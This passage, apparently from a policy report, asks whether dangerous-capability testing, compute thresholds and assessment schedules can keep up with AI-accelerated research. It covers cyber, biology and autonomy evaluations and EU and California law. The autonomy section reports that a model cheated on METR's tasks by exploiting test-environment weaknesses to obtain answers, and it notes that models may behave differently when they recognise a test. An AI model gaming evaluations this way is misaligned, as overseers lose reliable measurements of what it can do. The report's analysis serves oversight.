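Developers also run their own cyber tests, which can lead them to add safeguards. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated at launch as High in cybersecurity under its own thresholds. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests. It also used automated monitors to route high-risk traffic to a less capable model, as described in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

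Six months later the company reached the same kind of conclusion about the next level, Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

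Benchmarks alone could not show whether Astra met the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so the test could not register any further improvement. OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen the material in training. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In assessments led by experts, Astra then found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. The threshold sets no required score, and OpenAI based its decision on all of this evidence together.

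OpenAI then placed substantial restrictions on Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development, including some training that it had paused after the Hugging Face break-in. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it reserved the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers, a limit that Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported two days earlier. For internal use, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved versions of the model, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment test that a model must pass first. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse.

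The downstream approach worked here much as its supporters would want. OpenAI found a dangerous ability before release, and it had already published a threshold that determined what it should do next. Part of the evidence was expert judgement, which was strong evidence because it concerned a working attack on a real browser.

OpenAI's designations below Critical are less informative. OpenAI treated both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 as High, although GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 11 steps on The Last Ones and never finished, while GPT-5.5 averaged 22 and sometimes finished. The label stayed the same through almost seven months of rapid progress, so an outsider could not have used it to judge how close the next level was. A capability also triggers a designation only if the company has set a threshold for it. Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones than GPT-5.5 but triggered nothing in Anthropic's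 policy, which has no cyber threshold.

### Biology

Nobody can build a biological counterpart to Zero Energy, because a full test would mean making and releasing a weapon. Testers measure parts of the path instead. Anterola and colleagues divide that path into six stages, from planning an attack to avoiding detection. An attacker has to get through all six, so the chance of success is a product:

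P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

Each p is the chance of getting through one stage, given success at the earlier stages. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of planning correctly and a 1% chance of managing everything after that. The overall chance is 0.5%. A perfect planning assistant would raise it only to 1%, while an assistant that raised the chance of managing the later stages from 1% to 5% would raise the overall chance to 2.5%.

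Models already answer questions about planning an attack as well as the tests can measure. The later stages depend more on materials, equipment and practical skill, and testers measure them least. Anterola and colleagues think these physical barriers still hold but are weakening as laboratories automate. They also point out that at some stages an attacker can choose among several routes and needs only one to work, so a calculation that assumes a single route understates the danger.

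A good test for this purpose would be unsaturated and validated across the field, and it would cover the whole path to harm. Anterola and colleagues looked for such a test and found that every candidate failed to meet at least one of these criteria. The table lists four of these candidates.

| Test | Saturated? | Validated? | Part of the path covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (hard questions about laboratory work) | No: best models about 52%, experts about 22% | Yes | Practical laboratory knowledge |
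| Long written questions on biological threats | Yes | Yes | Planning |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory instructions) | Nearly | Yes | Planning and some laboratory knowledge |
| Anthropic's expert trials | Has no maximum score | Only within Anthropic | Most of the path |

Models have passed the expert standard on the Virology Capabilities Test but have not reached the maximum score, and nobody knows what score between 52% and 100% would mean that a novice could succeed in a laboratory. Cyber testers can check their results against real break-ins and known software flaws. But there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody can compare the score from even a well-designed biological test with real events.

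#### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence comes from a study that put beginners in a laboratory, close to the experiment Karnofsky described. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Working alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

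The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

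The interval runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling of success, so this result does not prove that the models were harmless. The trial also turned out to be too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculate that, because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

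The trial showed that a model's high score on a question-based test is a poor guide to what a beginner can do with it. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But people with AI models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so a longer trial might have found a larger effect. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

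Companies acted before they had this evidence. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as past its lower biological threshold in May 2025, a month before the trial began, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology that August, though it said it had no definitive evidence. Acting early was sensible. But if a company adds safeguards to each new model because it cannot rule out danger, the threshold no longer distinguishes between models. The company gets the protection that the downstream approach calls for without having detected anything. The question then becomes whether a model reaches the next threshold, which concerns help for experts.

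At that upper level, the main evidence is a series of trials that Anthropic runs itself. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 raised the scores of laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments) to 1.82 times the unaided level, and that Claude Opus 4.5 raised them to 1.97 times six months later. Anthropic had set its warning signal in advance at 2 times the unaided level.

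The result was 1.97 against a limit of 2, but the samples were small and Anthropic reported no intervals, so a repeat might well have exceeded the limit. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor, with more critical errors, which could be a real decline or noise. Only Anthropic runs these trials, so nobody outside can repeat them. They are closer to the real danger than any benchmark, but they can't support a decision that depends on a few hundredths.

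#### What half a year's delay costs

Hong and colleagues held their last session on 22 August 2025 and published on 18 February 2026, 180 days later. The newest models their participants had used were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in the trial's final weeks. By publication, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex. The paper's title includes "mid-2025", but readers in February 2026 wanted to know about the models available by then.

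New models now arrive every few weeks. The log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows six additions between 4 February and 8 May 2026, and METR, which tests autonomy, still had no results for three other recent models. An eight-week laboratory trial cannot keep up with that pace, even if its organisers write up the results quickly.

Models at Northfield, the invented company, gain 12 points a year, and its alert is set six points below the danger level. If Northfield relied on a study that took 180 days to appear, its models would gain about six points during the wait, which is the whole margin. At twice the pace, they would gain about 12.

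Northfield could run the trial itself and read the results the day it ended. If the trial began the day its model crossed the alert and took two months in the laboratory, Northfield would have four months left at the original pace, exactly as long as its safeguards take. At twice the pace, it would have one month left and would finish the safeguards three months late, even though the trial would be just as accurate.

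How long a trial's result stays useful depends on what it found. If a trial shows that a model gives novices dangerous help, the model's successors probably do too, so the finding stays useful. A reassuring result applies only to the models in the trial, so faster research makes it obsolete. Hong and colleagues' result is closer to the reassuring kind.

### Autonomy

Autonomy tests are the least direct of the three tests. Whether an AI system could act outside human control depends on what it can do alone and what it would try to do. METR mostly tests ability, because it thinks ability is the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models.

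METR's main measure is the time horizon. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an estimate of how long each one takes a skilled person. It runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is one half. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person two hours, not that it can work for two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

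To find the halfway point, METR needs tasks that a model often fails. It has few that are long enough for the best current models, so it warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable. Mythos Preview was the first model in that range. The Decoder quotes METR as calling such measurements "unstable and less meaningful than at ranges with better task coverage." METR adds that it could still use its tasks to identify a model far more capable than the best ones known. The test can therefore detect a sudden large jump, but it could miss a series of smaller ones, and a doubled pace of progress might appear as such a series.

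Even below 16 hours, the figures are rough. METR (2026) put the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for models near the top of the range. Horizons also vary with the kind of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen than on software and research tasks. A single horizon is therefore a poor summary of what a model could do unsupervised in the world. METR's evaluations also take at least one to two weeks, which is far quicker than a laboratory trial but still a large part of the time between releases.

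When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In some tasks it exploited weaknesses in the test environment to get information about the answers. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts, which made the measure unreliable for this model.

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
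|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, on the standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. If cheating counts as success, the model could handle tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

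None of the three ways of scoring cheating is obviously right. Counting every case as a failure could understate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to do the task honestly, but counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Getting around a test's limits is also relevant to whether people can keep control of a system, but a time horizon does not measure this. A model that recognises a test may also not behave as it would elsewhere, which would distort the result.

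METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Because its own measure had failed, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

That was probably a reasonable judgement in June 2026, but relying on the trend is a problem for the detection claim. A long-term trend is a good guide to the next model only while progress continues at roughly its past rate, and faster research would change that rate. The more automation speeds up progress, the more likely testers are to underestimate a new model if they rely on the trend. The benchmark scores gave METR some protection against this mistake, but they came from the company whose model it was testing.

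## Can compute thresholds catch the systems that automated research yields?

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating spoiled METR's measurement, so METR had to rely partly on scores from OpenAI. A model can't change its training compute by cheating on a test, and its developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before the run starts. The EU and California both use compute thresholds to decide which models their safety rules cover. The downstream approach therefore depends on these thresholds, because the law may not require anyone to assess a dangerous model that falls below them.

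### How developers count training computation

In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers can choose between two main methods. One uses the design of the model. For many large language models the count is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D the number of tokens in training. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* gives an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8×10^25 FLOP for it. By the formula, that corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens.

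The other method uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is the average share of that speed in use. Suppose Northfield trains on 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of NVIDIA's H100, and uses half of that speed on average. The run then performs 10^19 operations a second, so it reaches 10^25 FLOP in under 12 days and 10^26 in just under four months. The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that is accurate to within 30%.

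### What the EU and California lines trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, and it may learn this before training starts. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, and the July 2026 amendments to the Act did not defer these duties, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

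A developer can try to show that its model is not among the most advanced, but the model's safeguards don't exempt it from the rules. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains or starts training a model above that threshold must publish a report when releasing a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish and follow a safety framework. These developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

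*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) and the Frontier Model Forum both treat compute thresholds as a first filter. These thresholds do not mark a level of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research has found models above 10^26 FLOP to be particularly likely to be capable of catastrophe. Legislators first proposed that threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

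It is acceptable for a compute threshold used as a filter to flag some harmless models, because the assessments that follow should clear them. Missing a dangerous model is much harder to correct, since there may be no later test to find it.

### The same ability for less computation

Researchers keep finding better model designs and training methods, so a given level of ability needs less computation each year. This is called algorithmic efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency improves about threefold a year. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

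months = 12 × log 10 / log g

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP would need 10^25 about 25 months later. If automation doubled the pace of research, two years of progress would take one year. The requirement would then fall ninefold a year, and the same reduction would take about 13 months.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a higher rate of about sixfold a year, which would shorten the 25 months to 15, or to 8 at twice the pace. The estimate is very uncertain. As a check, the researchers looked for models that matched an earlier model's abilities with less computation. They found yearly reductions ranging from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but considered this method quite unreliable because they had so little data.

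| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Months to a tenfold fall | Months if research is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 | 20 |
| 3-fold | 25 | 13 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 8 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 6 |
| 400-fold | 5 | 2 |

Nobody can therefore say with much confidence when it will become possible to train a given model with less computation than a given threshold. The estimates are also for general ability, so the computation needed for a specific dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly. Still, doubling the pace of decline halves the time in every row of the table.

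Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of training a model to a given ability by about 3.9-fold a year, or tenfold in 20 months. A small company that cannot afford to match this year's leading model might be able to do so in two or three years.

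The calculation assumes the company has access to the new methods. If Northfield's agents discover a more efficient model design and the company keeps it secret, only Northfield benefits at first. Other developers catch up when someone publishes the method, steals it or finds it independently. Doubling the pace of research inside one leading company would not immediately halve these times for everyone else.

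### What the count leaves out

The final training run accounts for only part of the computation used to develop a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's abilities, with several exceptions. California's statute describes what to include much more briefly, and its description may not be complete.

| Use of computation | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
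|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data | Counts, including discarded samples | No mention |
| Training a larger model for a smaller one to learn from (distillation) | Need not count | No mention |
| Exploratory experiments | Need not count if they help only through what people learn | No mention |
| Running the model after release | Outside the definition | No mention |

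The exception for experiments fits automated research badly. It covers computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as a research project that leads to a more efficient training method. At Northfield, AI agents read the results and choose the next experiment. On a literal reading, the exception doesn't cover their experiments, which might then count under the general rule. The Commission says its list of exceptions may change as technology evolves, but its examples don't address the computation a developer uses to run AI agents as researchers.

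Counting the compute used to search for a design could make a large difference. Suppose Northfield's agents use 9×10^25 FLOP to find a more efficient design, and Northfield then trains a new model with 8×10^24. The model is below the EU's threshold if only the training counts, but if the search counts too, the total is 9.8×10^25, nearly ten times the threshold.

Including the search would create another problem, because one discovery can improve many later models. A regulator could assign the whole search to every model that benefits, or divide it among them by some rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a model whose design came from a covered model should also count as covered, and whether the answer should change if people contributed substantially to the discovery. A regulator could settle these questions, but the answers would be complicated, and developers would have an incentive to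 stay just below the threshold.

This missing computation is already substantial. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* summarises media reports indicating that OpenAI used most of its computation in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or running models for customers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, although the total including experiments was probably higher. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the further training that follows the main run on a large body of text.

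According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Instead, it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even as OpenAI's models improved. The drop may have been temporary, since Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more than GPT-4.5. But METR also found that larger training runs did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up, which suggests that training compute can fail to reflect an acceleration.

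Both laws count later training by the same developer. In the EU, the developer must monitor the total throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if further training takes it over the threshold. Yet a large gain in ability may barely change the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20% of a model's training computation. At 20%, including it raises the count by only a quarter. The share may have grown, but the count would still measure the computation used rather than how much the model improved.

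Models can also improve without further training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, a 2024 model, to reason before answering, and o1 performed better with more computation per question. Developers can also run many small models together. The EU's count of training compute excludes this later computation, even if it enables a model below the threshold to do what previously required one above it.

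In the EU, different rules apply when a company modifies someone else's model. The company takes on its own duties as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If it can't estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. A more efficient training method could let the company add a dangerous ability with far less computation.

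California's definition is harder to apply here. It counts computation used for later modifications toward a model's total, but a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to reach the threshold. A small company that uses little computation to modify another developer's 10^26 FLOP model therefore seems to fall outside the definition. SB 1047 would have addressed this case explicitly with a separate threshold of 3×10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

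### Leading developers and those behind them

Compute thresholds still work reasonably well for the companies most likely to produce a dangerous model first. By the Austrian estimate, Llama 3 405B already used nearly four times the EU's threshold in 2024. Leading developers also have little reason to use efficiency gains only to make the same model with less computation, since they can use all the computation they have to train a better one. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold legislators set now.

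This reply is strong for the largest models but weaker for a leading company's smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that o1-mini almost certainly would have fallen below SB 1047's threshold, even though it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Normally this wouldn't matter much, because if a company's strongest model passed its tests, a weaker one from the same family probably would too. But automated research could produce a new design that makes a smaller model the company's strongest. A company that applies its own framework to every major release would still test that model, but the compute threshold wouldn't require it to.

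Compute thresholds will probably fail more seriously with later, smaller developers. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold in a year, a follower could then match any model that originally needed less than 3×10^25 FLOP while staying below the EU's threshold. If research were twice as fast and the methods had spread, that limit would rise to 9×10^25 FLOP.

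EU law also defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to change as abilities increase. A developer behind the frontier whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could therefore argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced. But a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon does not become safer when better models appear. The Commission may have some room to keep such a model covered because it also considers how risks evolve, though faster research would let developers make this argument sooner.

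California's legislators anticipated this problem in SB 53, whose findings state that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. They left this gap partly to avoid burdening small companies. That choice is reasonable if testing at the leading companies gives enough warning. Northfield might find a dangerous ability two years before a small developer can reproduce it, which would give governments time to strengthen defences or change the law. Governments would have only one year if small developers caught up twice as fast.

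### Lowering the lines

The Commission can change the EU's threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. California's process is slower. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but the Legislature has to adopt them. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a large developer, but legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

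*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that regulators adjust compute thresholds when broad capability tests show that a model has reached a known level with less computation than earlier models needed. The proposal is part of a plan for pausing AI development, but it could also work for a threshold used as a filter. It would require tests that remain useful as models improve, and the paper would add a substantial safety margin because current tests are imprecise.

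Even if regulators updated the threshold perfectly, they would have to examine a great many harmless models to find the dangerous ones. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10^25 to about 1.1×10^24 FLOP after two years. If research moved twice as fast, it would have to lower it to about 1.2×10^23. The Commission already uses 10^23 as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose, so the rules for systemic risk would then apply to almost every general-purpose model above that size.

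If the threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP, it may also cover too many models. As computation gets cheaper, more companies can train models above it, including companies well behind the frontier. Regulators would have to raise the threshold to follow the frontier but lower it to catch models at a fixed level of danger, so no single number can serve both purposes for long.

### Regulating the developer

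Ball and Ramakrishnan would solve much of this by basing the trigger on the company. Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only illustrative. A legislature could instead count only spending on computation, or combine spending with a compute threshold.

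A spending test handles automated research better than a compute count for each model, because it includes experiments and the cost of running agents. A regulator also would not have to decide which model each experiment belonged to. According to Epoch, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024 and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025. That would have put it well over Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold in both years, however small its final training runs were.

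A rule for developers can also cover risks that no single model's compute count reflects. If Northfield stored its agents' more efficient design carelessly and a competitor stole it, the competitor could train dangerous models with less compute. Better security at Northfield would slow the spread of methods that small developers depend on. Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest that a covered company could disclose major new abilities at regular intervals, including those of models still in training, without anyone having to define what counts as a new model.

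Companies might try to stay under a threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could prevent this with the tests of common control already used in banking law, and that evasion would be easier to notice among the few companies at the frontier. They admit "we do not have any very good answer" to dangerous models from smaller developers, but suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient.

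Their spending test is therefore a good fix for the compute count at large companies, but it doesn't solve the problem of followers. It would also need updating, for the same reason as a compute threshold. If the cost of training a system to a given ability falls 3.9-fold a year, a $1 billion training run would cost about $260 million a year later. Ball and Ramakrishnan still have a good practical argument for their trigger, since the list of frontier companies probably changes more slowly than the technology.

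SB 53 also has a revenue test for developers, but this narrows the law's coverage. The main duties apply only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in revenue. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators responded to opposition by raising the revenue figure from $100 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. A company with only efficient models below 10^26 FLOP would therefore be outside the law, whatever its revenue.

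Revenue is also a poor guide to a company's research. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, train a model above 10^26 FLOP and use it to automate its own research without selling anything. SB 53 would require it to report critical incidents, but not to have a safety framework or send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it once its planned research spending for the year exceeded $1 billion. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, counted three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks by August, so the choice between revenue and spending could matter beyond California.

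A legislature could adopt the spending test and still follow the downstream approach by requiring covered companies only to assess their models for dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules that can also address a company's procedures and activities, which could include how it supervises the AI systems that do its research.

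## What happens inside a company between two assessments?

Even a law that covers every leading developer leaves open when each one must test its models. The timing claim, the last of the four in the downstream argument, holds only if testers find a dangerous ability early enough for the developer to install safeguards. That depends on the assessment interval, the time between dangerous-capability assessments of a developer's best model. During the interval, a developer may train a stronger model and use it for research while the latest test results are still for the old one.

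### When developers assess their models

Assessments usually take place before a release. Testers then know which model customers will get, and the company has a strong reason to finish the work because it wants to launch. But testing before release doesn't limit how long the company can use the model internally first. The better a model is at AI research, the more a company gains by using it before its competitors can, so the period of internal use could grow as automation advances.

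Assessments at fixed dates, such as every six months, avoid that problem because they can cover whatever models exist at the time, released or not. But the interval stays the same when research speeds up, so more progress happens between assessments.

Some early frameworks tied assessments to progress instead. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted upwards for more efficient methods. Google DeepMind's first, from 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold rise or six months of fine-tuning. If effective compute grows twice as fast, a fourfold rise takes half as long, so the tests become more frequent without a change to the policy. But effective compute is hard to measure, especially when a model improves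 through many small changes to its later training.

OpenAI's 2025 framework is looser. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers agents used only inside the company, but only if they substantially advance what OpenAI's systems can do, and OpenAI decides what counts as substantial. Anthropic now writes risk reports about its models as a group, including one in February 2026 and another in August.

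A periodic report can be out of date before its reviewers finish. The February report covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and METR published its review of the section on automated research on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

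### What the laws require for internal use

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also review their assessments when deciding whether to release a model or to use it extensively inside the company.

Developers must send the state quarterly summaries of any assessment of these risks, but the statute leaves the timing of assessments largely to each developer's framework. A developer with no new assessment in a quarter would therefore have little to send, and it can also give the state a different reasonable schedule in writing. The summaries go to a state office, not to the public, but they could still be useful because officials would at least know how old the latest assessment was.

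Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to assessing systemic risk throughout a model's life. They run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they define in advance. These can be dates, amounts of computation, stages of development or changes in who can use the model. A developer then fully assesses the risk and reports to the EU's AI Office before it puts the model on the market. For its most capable models on the market, it must normally update that report at least every six months.

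The trigger points could cover internal use well if, for example, a company required a test before giving a new model to its research staff. But the Code lets signatories choose their own triggers. The six-month rule applies only to models already on the market, and the model that matters most for automated research may not have been released.

### Eleven weeks of access to Anthropic

The most detailed outside account of research inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers worked on it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They had access to Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November.

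METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything would prevent a further acceleration. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computation, headcounts, code statistics, spending on agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a small number of requests and kept some particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore had to rely on Anthropic's own scores.

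Those scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne's summary in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It shares few benchmarks with Epoch's public data, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those on the public index.

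METR estimates that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It also judged, partly from evidence it couldn't publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Most of the team, but not all, agreed with the central estimate.

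The interval around 1.9 understates the uncertainty, because it reflects only the error in each model's score. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain. However, Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that METR also tried other statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models, and that almost every version gave a figure around two.

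#### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. This estimate was subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, before AI's contribution grew.

Most of that contribution came from helping human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but staff described early signs that this could change soon.

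In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had voted quickly with emoji and individual productivity is different from company-wide progress. Cotra (2026) showed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the figure could still be consistent with a doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

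Her calculation starts from the fact that model capabilities depend on training computation as well as on better methods. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, a speed-up in methods of a factor a requires an increase in labour of

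L = a²

That gives a factor of four to nine. Cotra raised her estimate to about ten because each new improvement takes more work as researchers use up the easier ideas. The agreement with the polls may be due to chance, since both the model and the polls are rough.

#### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and identify the conclusions that depended on it, but could not publish it.

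Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued, as quoted by ETV Bharat, that revealing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster and so make the risks worse. That is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy also helps a company protect its commercial lead. Outside readers can't judge how much of the redacted material needed protection.

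They therefore have to trust METR, which depends on companies for access. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project, that the co-author declined, and that METR's revised rules would require someone in that position to withdraw. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but they give it access to models and let it use them for free.

### What released models could not show

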